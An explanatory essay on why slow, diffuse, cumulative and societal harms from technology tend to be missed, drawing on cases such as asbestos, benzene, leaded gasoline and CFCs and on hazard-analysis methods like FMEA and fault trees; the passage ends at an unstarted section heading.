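# Why diffuse, cumulative and societal harms are missed more often than acute accidents

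## What the three kinds of harm are, and what it means to miss one

A car crash can kill a person within a second. Car exhaust worsens the air for everyone who lives along the road, and the resulting illness may appear years later, in people who might have fallen ill anyway. A common claim about new technologies is that people list sudden accidents like the crash early, but leave slower harms like those from exhaust off the list, fail to measure them, or measure them and do nothing. The claim applies now to artificial intelligence, where developers and regulators are deciding which harms to list and test for.

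The claim is plausible, but some evidence counts against a simple version of it. The geographer Robert Kates wrote in *Managing Technological Hazards* (1986) that people in industrialized countries had become less concerned with the acute consequences of the car than with the chronic consequences of toxic chemicals. The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, kept good figures on car accidents, but nobody had good figures on chronic chemical harm, either because scientists did not understand the causes or because the effects had yet to appear. Whether people had "missed" a harm that they worried about but could not count depends on what "missed" means, and "harm" must be defined first.

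### Acute accidents and slow harms

An acute accident is harm that follows quickly from an identifiable event, such as an explosion, a crash or a poisoning. *Identifying Technological Hazards*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, lists examples that closely fit this definition, including airplane crashes, dam failures, hazardous materials releases, power failures and train derailments. An investigator could identify the date and place of any of them.

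Diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom bears a small part of it or a small added risk. Suppose a cold remedy makes people slightly drowsy. Patients take ten million doses a year, and each dose raises the taker's chance of dying in a crash that day by one in a million, so the remedy kills ten people a year on average. This harm is diffuse but not cumulative, because the drowsiness is gone by the next morning, and not societal, because it damages no institution. It also consists entirely of acute accidents. Police record each death as an ordinary crash, so although the crashes are easy to find, their connection to the remedy is very hard to detect.

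Cumulative harm builds up through repeated or continued exposure, and may appear only after a delay or past a threshold. Harm can be cumulative without being diffuse. When a metalworker goes deaf after standing beside a loud press for twenty years, all of the harm falls on one person.

Resistance to biocides (chemicals that kill unwanted organisms, such as antibiotics and pesticides) is both cumulative and diffuse because it builds up over many prescriptions and sprayings. It also has something like a threshold. In Mongabay's *Novel entities* (2021), Peter Søgaard Jørgensen of the Stockholm Resilience Centre calls the state in which organisms resist every available biocide a "danger zone". The longer they stay in it, the greater the risk that fully resistant organisms will spread. A 2018 analysis he led found that gram-negative bacteria were already there.

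Societal harm is harm to institutions, markets, shared knowledge or common habits, and nobody can find it by examining one user at a time. *Technological hazard*, a page on the United Nations disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, describes a growing dependence on large computer networks, whose disruption could interrupt banking, health care, energy and much else. A clinic that gives up its paper records has probably made a sensible choice, and an inspector would find nothing wrong there, but health care as a whole is vulnerable because nearly all clinics have done the same.

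Societal harm can be sudden. For example, a faulty trading program could make the prices on an exchange meaningless for one afternoon, with the losses falling on a handful of firms. That single event would damage a market, so the harm would be societal without being cumulative or diffuse.

"Slow harm" therefore refers to harm that is diffuse, cumulative or societal and has no single event to mark it. This includes car exhaust but not the trading failure. Many cases have more than one of these properties. Exhaust spreads across a city and also accumulates in the lungs of someone who breathes it for decades. Driving also becomes a shared habit that a town's residents cannot easily drop once shops and jobs have moved out of walking distance. A slow harm can also determine how severe a later acute accident is, as when a network fails after the last clinic has thrown out its paper files.

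### A difference of degree

In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) treated the difference between acute and slow hazards as a matter of degree. They described each hazard by a set of physical, biological and social features, including delay and persistence, and expressed each feature as a quantity. They called the resulting profile "hazardousness", and it was much broader than the conventional definition of risk. In pilot experiments it appeared to capture a large part of lay people's concern about hazards, and they suggested it as an orderly way to set priorities.

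When delay is measured as a quantity, the difference between acute and slow harms is one of degree. The delay is seconds for a collision and decades for asbestos, and other hazards fall throughout the range between them. PreventionWeb similarly distinguishes hazards by their intensity, speed of onset, duration and the area they cover. An analyst can still draw a line between acute and slow harms, but has to explain where it falls and why.

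In *Managing Technological Hazards* Kates drew from the 1983 work five traits that mark out extremely hazardous technologies, with an example of each:

- intentional design as a biocide (chemical pesticides)
- latency combined with long potency in materials (asbestos)
- the potential for catastrophic effects (jumbo jets)
- a persistent, ubiquitous capacity to inflict harm (motor vehicles)
- a capacity, not yet quantified, to cause damage of global extent (acid rain)

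Sudden catastrophe is one of the five entries. Kates put the car and the jumbo jet in separate entries. An air crash can kill hundreds of people at once, whereas cars kill a few at a time, everywhere and every day, so their toll is spread out like that of a diffuse harm even though each crash is acute. The acid rain entry shows a limit of the method, because the scheme was based on quantities but had to include a trait whose quantity nobody yet knew.

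How long a harm takes to appear is also separate from how catastrophic it is. A harm that takes thirty years to appear can still kill more people than an explosion. *Science, Society, and America's Nuclear Waste*, a set of American teaching materials, reproduces a grouping of risk characteristics from research that Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1980. It places delayed effects with risks that are new, unobservable, and unknown both to science and to the people exposed, and catastrophic effects with risks that people dread, cannot control and did not choose.

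Societal harm fits these scales badly. *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk*, an appendix in a National Academies volume, lists forty characteristics of hazards from seven works, including the 1983 paper. Several would help to score a diffuse or cumulative harm: the delay of effects, recurrence, the size of the population at risk, the spatial distribution of risks, and whether exposure is continuous or occasional. The entries about institutions cover whether an institution can control the hazard and whether people have confidence in regulators. None of the forty directly measures damage to an institution, a market or a body of shared knowledge.

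### From a list to a measurement

Hazard identification is the step in risk assessment in which people list possible sources of harm. They have to do this before they can estimate how likely each one is. A risk list is any document that names the harms an organization will assess or a law requires people to assess.

*Strengthening disaster preparedness and health security in Niger state, Nigeria* describes one such exercise, which followed a World Health Organization method. Participants brainstormed, reviewed documents and settled on 18 hazards. They then rated each hazard's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings to get a risk index. A hazard that nobody listed at the start therefore got no risk index. The examples of technological hazards were industrial accidents, road traffic crashes and boat mishaps. All of these are acute, which is a reasonable choice for an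 exercise in disaster preparedness.

Four more terms describe what stands between a listed hazard and a good estimate of its harm: exposure, background rate, attribution and latency.

Exposure means how many people use or encounter a technology, how much of it, and for how long. If people take ten million doses of the imaginary cold remedy in a year, it kills ten of them. If they take only ten thousand doses of the same remedy, there is about a one in a hundred chance that it kills anyone.

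The background rate is how often an outcome occurs without the technology under study. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, the ten deaths caused by the remedy raise the total by 0.025%. Even when an outcome changes a lot, its cause can be unclear. Annenberg Learner, an educational publisher, reports that the share of children with asthma rose from 3.6% in 1980 to 5.8% in 2005. It describes triggers including pollen, dust mites, cockroaches, cigarette smoke, gas stoves and traffic. The rise is easy to see, but the two percentages alone are not enough to tell how much of it, if any, traffic caused. Attribution means showing that one technology, and not something else, caused a harm.

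A falling background rate can also hide harm. According to *Systemic Risks*, an essay on how societies handle risk, risks to life and health have declined steadily for decades, largely because of better diet, medicine, welfare provision and hygiene. If a technology adds deaths during such a decline, the total may still fall, only more slowly, and most people would take that for good news.

Latency is the time between exposure and visible harm. *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community*, an article about a chemical disaster at Graniteville, contrasts sudden releases of noxious material with the side effects of otherwise safe processes. With side effects, people may be unsure that a disaster has happened because the evidence arrives so late. The article's example is mountaintop mining that seemed safe but destroyed habitat years later. If exposure continues during the delay, many other people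 may already have been exposed enough to become ill by the time the first cases appear.

### Four ways to miss a harm

With these terms in hand, "missed" separates into four different failures:

1. Nobody thought of the harm.
2. Somebody thought of it, but it did not go on the list.
3. It went on the list, but nobody measured it.
4. Somebody measured it, but nobody acted.

Failures of imagination are most likely where a technology sets off a response in the world around it. Kates cites the ecologist C. S. Holling's work on surprise in complex biological and technological systems, and gives the interaction between pesticides and resistant insects as an example. Counting the insects a pesticide kills in a test would show that it works, but not how resistant the survivors' descendants will be after many seasons of spraying.

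An estimate of the total burden of technology illustrates the second failure. In *Methods for Analyzing and Comparing Technological Hazards*, Hohenemser, Goble and colleagues (1986) cite a figure of 17–31% for the share of US mortality associated with the undesired side effects of technology. They put the economic burden, including the cost of prevention and mitigation, at 7–12% of gross national product. They add that these estimates are incomplete and exclude a number of newly recognized hazards, which means that some hazards were missing from the total even though they had been recognized. The top of the mortality range is nearly twice the bottom, so attribution was evidently difficult even for the hazards that the estimate covered.

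Leaving a harm off a list counts as missing it only when the list is meant to cover harms of that kind. FEMA's examples do not include vehicle exhaust, for instance, but an agency that responds to emergencies has little reason to include it.

The chronic effects of toxic chemicals in the 1980s are an example of the third failure. People worried about these effects and tried to regulate them, but Kates saw clear limits to how well anyone could quantify low-level effects without major breakthroughs in understanding how they arise.

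The fourth failure, knowing about a harm but not acting on it, is harder to establish. Kates also noted that, ten or more years after most regulatory agencies were founded, federal air pollution standards covered only a few of the hundreds of known airborne toxic substances. Some of those substances may belong under the third failure instead, because regulators can know that a substance is toxic without knowing how many people it harms at the levels they breathe. Inaction can also be a decision. A government that estimates how many deaths a higher speed limit would cause, and raises the limit anyway, has not missed those deaths, whether or not the choice is right.

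The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Better statistics don't help when nobody has imagined a harm, and if scientists measured it long ago, more brainstorming is useless. The distinction also affects what a historical case can prove. If researchers warned of a harm for decades before anyone responded, the case is evidence of a failure to act and against a failure of imagination. Later sections identify which of the four failures each explanation accounts for.

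By the mid-1980s, specialists were paying attention to slow harms as a class. At a symposium in June 1985, the National Academy of Engineering discussed two groups of hazards, those from chronic, low-level exposures and those with a low probability and high consequences. Kates's chapter in the resulting book, *Hazards* (1986), describes attention shifting from better-understood hazards toward acid rain, the loss of stratospheric ozone and the build-up of carbon dioxide. Specialists had already identified all three, so any later failure to deal with them was a failure to measure or to act.

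## What the historical record shows

One way to test the claim is to check when people first warned of hazards whose harm is now well established. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of such hazards. The agency published 20 more in 2013, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*.

### Warnings that people ignored

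The editors of the first volume picked well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment. They asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed, and what later decision-makers might learn. Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Peter Infante, who wrote about the solvent benzene, had carried out the first cohort study of workers exposed to it. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), several groups of scientists advised the editors on topics, and outside experts reviewed the case studies.

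The European Environment Agency calls most of its cases "false negatives", but it has defined the term in two ways. In 2001 the term meant something that governments and others regarded as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. In 2013 it meant a case in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Only the first definition can include harms that nobody foresaw. The agency concluded in its 2001 volume that some costly consequences were unforeseeable, but that in many other cases people clearly ignored a warning.

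The dates in the table suggest that ignored warnings were common. The asbestos dates come from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* and the benzene dates from Infante's *Benzene*, both chapters of the 2001 volume. The other three rows are based on the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, the first part of the 2013 volume.

| Hazard | Early warning | Stronger action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
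| Asbestos (UK) | 1898: a factory inspector reports damaged lungs | 1999: a full ban takes effect | 101 years |
| Benzene (US) | 1897: doctors in Europe report bone marrow disease | 1987: workplace limit of 1 part per million | 90 years |
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1922: a chemist warns of lead dust in busy streets | 1970s: phase-out begins | about 50 years |
| Vinyl chloride, used to make PVC | from 1930: warnings from animals and people | 1974: governments respond | 44 years |
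| DBCP, a pesticide that made workers sterile | 1961: first warnings | 1977: factories begin to cut exposure | 16 years |

The length of these gaps depends heavily on which dates one picks. *Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) puts the early warnings about asbestos in the 1930s, and dates the bans on spraying it to the early 1970s and the general bans in Scandinavia to the early 1980s. By those dates, the delay in Sweden was about fifty years. Some slow harms are addressed sooner. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974, and the United States banned them from aerosols three years later.

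Lucy Deane, the inspector who warned about asbestos in 1898, described sharp, jagged particles and injured workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man with diseased lungs who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906 but added that factories now took more care over dust, and nobody looked into the nine deaths. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more, and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. Britain passed dust regulations the next year. Gee and Greenberg report that the authorities then brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

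So people had imagined asbestosis, listed it, measured it and even legislated against it, but they failed to act firmly enough. Good evidence on the cancers came later, in 1955 for lung cancer and around 1960 for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma was a shock because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause it, which nobody had predicted in 1898. But Gee and Greenberg point out that firm action against asbestosis would also have reduced the toll from mesothelioma. Järvholm and Burdorf cite an estimate of 255,000 asbestos deaths a year worldwide, 91% of them from exposure at work.

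The early asbestos cases were not diffuse, since ten people in one workroom are easy to find and count. Their illness was cumulative, but they were also factory workers with little power, and that may explain the neglect just as well as the illness's slow onset does.

Benzene only partly supports the claim that slow harms are missed more often than acute ones, because doctors noticed its acute hazard first but people kept dying from it. Mehlman (2008) lists a death from inhaling the vapor as early as 1862, 35 years before the first reports of blood disease. Infante reports that 13 people in Britain died from benzene's effects on the nervous system in the 1940s and 1950s. Early warnings did not prevent the slow harm either. Several investigators had advised manufacturers to switch to other solvents by 1939. In 1946 an American professional body recommended a limit of 100 parts per million,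 although doctors had already linked cases of poisoning to exposures of 25 and 10 parts per million. When the US Department of Labor tried to impose a limit of 1 part per million in 1977, the oil industry's trade association fought it in court, and the rule took another ten years. Infante and a colleague estimated that this last delay would cause 275 deaths from leukemia and multiple myeloma.

### Leaded gasoline

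Leaded gasoline allows a closer comparison than most of these cases because one additive caused both kinds of harm and the same officials had to respond to both. In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead prevented it.

The first warning, in 1922, was about slow harm to the public. The chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the chairman of General Motors whether anyone had looked into this, since people accumulate lead from tiny daily doses. Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about it but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

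General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had set up with DuPont and Standard Oil, comment on drafts and approve them before publication. It also required the bureau to write "ethyl" in place of "lead". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, declined to take part and called for an unbiased investigation.

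In October 1924 Ernest Oelgert, who worked with the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, began to hallucinate and died within days. Four of his colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers died at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. Reporters from *The New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at the DuPont plant, which workers called "the house of butterflies" because of the insects they hallucinated.

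New York State quickly banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death at the New Jersey plant, the Bureau of Mines published its animal tests and said that they showed no danger to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. The Surgeon General then called a conference for May 1925. He asked about slow poisoning with cumulative effects, so the factory deaths had brought attention to a harm that had received little more than an exchange of letters in 1922.

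At the conference, industry representatives said that leaded gasoline was essential to American progress, that the dead men had been careless and that the public was safe. Henderson compared lead to infectious disease as a threat to public health. He predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

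The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded gasoline, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had worked with leaded fuel. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel as long as regulations controlled how people handled it, and sales resumed that year. The committee also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and it asked the government to keep investigating. The government did not fund the work, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

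Officials therefore responded with precautions for workers and more research into the risk to the public, which the government left to the industry. The committee's method was also much better at finding poisoned workers than at finding harm to everyone else. A few months of examining adult men could not have revealed damage to children's learning and attention, which the European Environment Agency describes as mostly permanent and possible at doses that cause no obvious symptoms. The phase-out came 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning, and partly for a reason unrelated to lead's effects on health: lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had begun to fit to clean up exhaust.

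An Australian doctor linked lead paint to poisoned children in 1892. Much of Europe and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, mainly to protect painters, and children benefited too. The United States allowed it on interior surfaces until 1971. The harm to children was equally slow everywhere, but how soon they were protected depended partly on whether workers needed protection too.

### Children and social media

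None of these cases is a societal harm, but social media may be one. Two official lists fifteen years apart show how the view of its risks changed.

In 2008 nearly all of the US state attorneys general and the social network MySpace set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, led by Harvard researchers. Its final report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies*, covered sexual solicitation, harassment and bullying, and exposure to harmful content such as pornography. The task force found that bullying, usually by other children, was the most common threat. Each of these threats involves something identifiable happening to a particular child. They did not include the effect of spending several hours a day on the sites.

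The US Surgeon General's advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) still listed those risks and added others that build up with use, including lost sleep, poor body image, and symptoms of depression and anxiety. It cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. It also described benefits, such as support from friends, and concluded that nobody could yet say the platforms were safe enough for children.

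The difference is weak evidence that the first list missed a slow harm, for two reasons. First, the attorneys general had asked the task force mainly about tools, such as age checks, that would protect children from unwanted contact and content. Second, social media changed. Facebook did not add its "like" button until 2009, and few teenagers had smartphones at the time.

The larger problem is that researchers still disagree about whether there was a harm to miss. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. A National Academies committee concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. But Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), in *Social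 Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges as Facebook reached them one after another from 2004, and found that students' mental health worsened where it arrived. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation with screen time, though it concerns college students and an early version of one site. The case shows that a list changed, but it is not yet a confirmed example of a missed societal harm.

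### Accidents that came as a surprise

People have also been poor at foreseeing acute accidents, contrary to what the claim implies. In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates listed nine major surprises of the preceding fifteen years, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the chemical disaster at Bhopal, suicide truck bombs, poisoned Tylenol, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome. Only two of the nine, AIDS and natural carcinogens in food, are clearly slow. Kates estimated that hazardous surprises occurred about twice a year worldwide. He thought success made them worse, since a country with very pure food and drugs is more shocked when somebody poisons a painkiller.

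But an accident can surprise people even when assessors have already identified it as a hazard. Some assessors had considered an accident like Three Mile Island possible. An official study in 1975 put the chance of one between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs, a range too wide to be much use, and it left out human error. In the terms of the previous section, this was mostly a failure of measurement, as happened with the public's exposure to leaded gasoline.

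A list of surprises is probably biased toward acute accidents. People notice a meltdown on the day it happens, but they usually learn of a slow harm gradually, through a series of studies, and may never be surprised by it.

### Early alarms, true and false

Many people have also worried about slow harms too early, or about ones that never came. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, traced the pattern through dime novels, comic books, films, music and video games. In each case critics feared for children's morals or for society, so they had thought of a societal harm almost at once.

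Thierer found no evidence that the internet was causing society more trouble than earlier technologies had, and cited falling rates of youth crime, drug abuse and suicide in support. But the suicide rate among young Americans rose by more than half between 2007 and 2018, so it no longer supports his conclusion. The increase does not show that technology was to blame.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben explains how alarm about a new technology can come long before knowledge of its effects. When the technology spreads, the public worries and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, as they did with radio crime dramas in the 1940s, and good evidence takes years. By then a newer technology has taken over the public's attention, and the cycle begins again. If she is right, people usually raise concerns about new media early but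 move on before anyone has measured the harm.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, correctly warned about antibiotic resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945, the year American pharmacies began selling the drug to the public. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat, breeds resistant bacteria and passes them to his wife, who dies. Fleming described how resistance could arise and spread in one household, but he did not describe the effects of mass use. One such use, the routine feeding of antibiotics to farm animals to make them grow faster, became one of the European Environment Agency's 14 cases.

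How often are such alarms false? Industry representatives offered the agency some examples for the 2001 volume, but none survived scrutiny. For the 2013 volume Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for them systematically. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from critics of regulation, and checked each against the scientific literature. Their full table breaks down as follows:

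- 32 cases in which the science was still unsettled
- 28 real risks
- 11 alarms that never led to regulation
- 7 cases in which the critics had looked at only part of the risk
- 6 cases in which reducing one risk would have increased another
- 4 true false alarms

The four were the American swine flu vaccination program of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a crop disease that did less damage than farmers feared. They were not all harmless. The government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people.

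Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their count depends heavily on their definition, which included a case only if regulators had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the risk was absent. The scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would bring the total to 15, and some of the 32 unsettled cases may also prove to be false alarms. That is still a minority, and it is strong evidence against the idea that most complaints of overregulation are justified.

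Hansen and Tickner studied the same 88 cases to answer a different question, but most of the cases concern slow harms, such as cancer from food additives, pesticide residues, acid rain and global warming. Somebody had raised the alarm about every one, so twentieth-century failures to deal with slow harms did not come from a general inability to think of them.

### What the collections leave out

The agency's cases cannot show how often people neglect slow harms, because the editors chose cases in which harm had occurred. Suppose that scientists gave 200 sound warnings about slow harms in the last century and that governments acted in time on 170 of them. A book about the other 30 would contain only cases of neglect, but so would a book about 30 cases if governments had acted in time on none of the 200. Five cases in the second volume illustrate quick responses, but these were also chosen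 as examples, and nobody has drawn a comparable sample of acute hazards.

Hindsight adds to the problem. An author who has to find the first credible warning will usually find one and, unlike officials at the time, knows which of many competing warnings turned out to be correct. In 1898, for example, Deane named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades to worry about.

The collections are also biased in the other direction, because they include only harms that somebody has identified and traced to a cause. If a technology slightly raised the rate of a common disease and no one worked out why, the case would appear in neither volume. The finding that most of these harms came with warnings may therefore reflect how the cases were selected, and failures of imagination and measurement are probably underrepresented.

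The range of subjects is narrow as well. Of the 14 cases that the European Environment Agency lists for its 2001 volume, all but overfishing, medical radiation and mad cow disease concern a chemical, a mineral or a drug. CHE (2013), an environmental health network, groups the cases from both volumes. Its list adds ecosystems, genetically modified crops, mobile phones and nuclear accidents, but nothing about markets, institutions or shared knowledge. The evidence is therefore best for cumulative harm from toxic substances, thinner for truly diffuse harm, and almost absent for societal harm.

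With toxic substances whose effects build up over years, someone often gave a sound warning early, but measurement and effective action lagged by decades. The record therefore does not support the simple claim that people foresee accidents but fail to think of slow harms. Sudden deaths could bring a response within days, as they did with leaded gasoline, but the lasting precautions tended to cover the people who had visibly been hurt. For societal harms, the record supports only the weaker claim that alarms come early and often, and that good evidence about which of them are true comes late.

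## How hazards are listed, and why events dominate the list

Engineers designing a new product have no record of past harm to consult, so they have to work out what could go wrong. Three standard methods are failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from a part that fails; a hazard and operability study, which starts from a deviation from the design; and a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event.

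A 1920s household refrigerator can illustrate all three methods, although engineers only developed them between the 1940s and the 1960s. It cooled food by pumping a substance such as sulfur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia around a loop of tubing. If the tubing leaked, the fumes could poison the family.

### Three starting points

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually has five steps:

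1. The team divides the product into parts, or a process into steps.
2. It writes down the ways in which each part could fail.
3. It works out what each failure would do to the rest of the product and to people.
4. It scores each failure, often from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.
5. It multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest results first.

One entry for the refrigerator would be a cracked tube. Its effect would be poisonous gas in the kitchen, so the team would give it a high severity score. Ericson (1999), in slides on fault trees, describes FMEA as a "bottom up" analysis that follows a single thread at a time.

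The resulting lists can be very long. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports on teams at two hospitals that listed potential failures in their intensive care units. One team found 378 and judged 18 of them unacceptable, and the other found 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. According to the article, FMEA is highly capable of identifying all potential failures, but the length of a list does not show how many failures it leaves out.

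Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's drawings one section at a time and states what each section is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe possible deviations. In the refrigerator, "more pressure" might come from a blocked valve and could burst a joint. For each plausible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and any existing safeguards.

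A fault tree works backward from an effect to its causes. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, until reaching basic events whose frequency somebody can estimate.

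Suppose the top event is a poisoned family. It requires a leak AND a closed kitchen. A cracked tube (1 in 1,000 each year) OR a worn seal (2 in 1,000) can cause the leak. The chance of a leak is roughly the sum, 3 in 1,000. If the kitchen is closed a tenth of the time, the chance of a poisoning is 3 in 10,000 a year.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree includes only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic, not every possible failure. Ericson similarly points out that a fault tree is not a hazard analysis, because analysts use it to find the root causes of an event they have already identified. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a guide to reliability and maintainability, advises analysts to choose their top events carefully because the method takes a long time.

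Suppose a product works exactly as designed and a billion people use it. An aerosol can, for example, is designed to release gas into the air. An FMEA team would list a burst can or a jammed nozzle, but a can that sprays properly has no failed part. In a HAZOP, the spray is the design intention, so there is no deviation to record. An analyst could draw a fault tree for "damage to the atmosphere", but only after somebody had suggested that damage as a top event, and the cans would appear in the tree as parts that worked. Leaded gasoline would have been just as hard to record with these methods, because it stopped engines from knocking, as intended.

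This is acceptable when engineers use the methods for their intended purpose, which is finding malfunctions. It becomes a problem when an organization treats the result as a complete list of harms. Some slow harms will then be missing because nobody thought of them, and others because somebody thought of them but the form had no row for them.

Accidents also influenced which methods organizations adopted. NASA says it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986 persuaded it of the value of fault trees. NASA also says the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island, although the official reactor study of 1975 had already used fault trees. An organization that adopts a method in response to an explosion or a meltdown will probably choose one that helps prevent another.

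### A refrigerant that passed the tests

Refrigerator makers dealt with the poisonings by changing the gas. Each of the older refrigerants was toxic, flammable or both, so in 1928 Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, looked for one that was neither. He and his colleagues chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 he demonstrated a CFC to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and then using it to blow out a candle.

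CFCs made refrigerators much safer for the family in the kitchen. An FMEA team would now give a cracked tube a low severity score, because the food might spoil but the leak would poison nobody. The fault tree for a poisoned family would lose its main branch, the refrigerant leak.

CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to breathe but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. According to *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the first paper on the threat to the ozone layer in June 1974. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from much of that light. They expected the gases to stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and to reach 10 to 30 times their concentration at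 the time.

Detecting CFCs in the air was not enough to reveal their harm. The British scientist James Lovelock had already measured them over the Atlantic, and reported in 1973 that he saw no hazard in them.

A safety team in 1928 might have asked where the refrigerant gas would go after it left the refrigerator, but it could hardly have listed ozone loss as a hazard, because nobody then knew that chlorine from the gas could destroy ozone. Missing the hazard was an excusable failure of imagination until the first paper on it appeared in 1974. The delay after that was mainly a failure to act, since governments took thirteen years to agree on international controls.

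Molina and Rowland worked at a university and did not sell refrigerants. In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates says society's best defense against technological surprise is scientists like them, who understand a technology but are independent of its development. He worried that such scientists were becoming scarcer, because in nuclear engineering, electronics and biotechnology the same people increasingly acted as scientists, developers and entrepreneurs.

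### What a trial can tell about later use

When accidents are independent of each other, an analyst can scale up the results of a trial with a simple formula:

expected harm = users × probability × loss

Probability here means each user's chance of an accident in a year, and loss means the harm done by each accident. The old refrigerator had a 3 in 10,000 chance of poisoning a family each year. A trial in 10,000 homes would produce about three poisonings a year, and a country with ten million refrigerators would have about 3,000. The risk to each home is the same in both cases, so the trial gives a fair picture of that risk. The imaginary cold remedy that makes drivers drowsy also follows this formula, so even a diffuse harm can grow in proportion to the number of users.

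CFCs follow another pattern, because this year's gas adds to what remains from earlier years:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + eN

S(t) is the level after t years, e is the yearly addition per user, N is the number of users, and d is the share that decays each year. Suppose d is 0.02, N is constant, and the level starts at zero. In the first year users add eN. In the second, 2% of this decays and users add eN again, so the level is 1.98eN. It keeps rising until the yearly decay, 0.02 × S, equals the yearly addition, eN, so it settles at 50eN. At this rate of decay the gas stays in the air for about 50 years on average, which is within Molina and Rowland's range.

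After t years the level reaches 1 − 0.98^t of its final value. At five years this is 9.6%, so researchers running a five-year trial see less than a tenth of the eventual build-up. The level takes about 34 years to reach half of its final value. A trial also involves far fewer people. If 1,000 people take part and a billion later use the product, the level at the end of the trial is about a ten-millionth of the final one.

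The harm may not be proportional to the level either. If it begins only once the level exceeds 30 times the amount added each year, there is no harm for about 45 years, and even a careful five-year trial will find none.

Assuming constant use is a simplification, and early figures are more misleading when use grows rapidly. If use grows by 10% a year for long enough, the level is only about 8 times the current year's addition. If use then stops growing, the level still rises sixfold before it settles.

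Under the two formulas, accidents stop as soon as people give up the product, but the build-up takes about 34 years to fall by half.

Testers can measure e by examining a single product, but not d, which depends on the atmosphere, the soil or the human body. The formula is too simple for some harms, even if testers know both numbers. Resistant bacteria, for instance, multiply, so they can spread even while doctors prescribe no more antibiotics than before.

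### Harms that depend on how people reorganize

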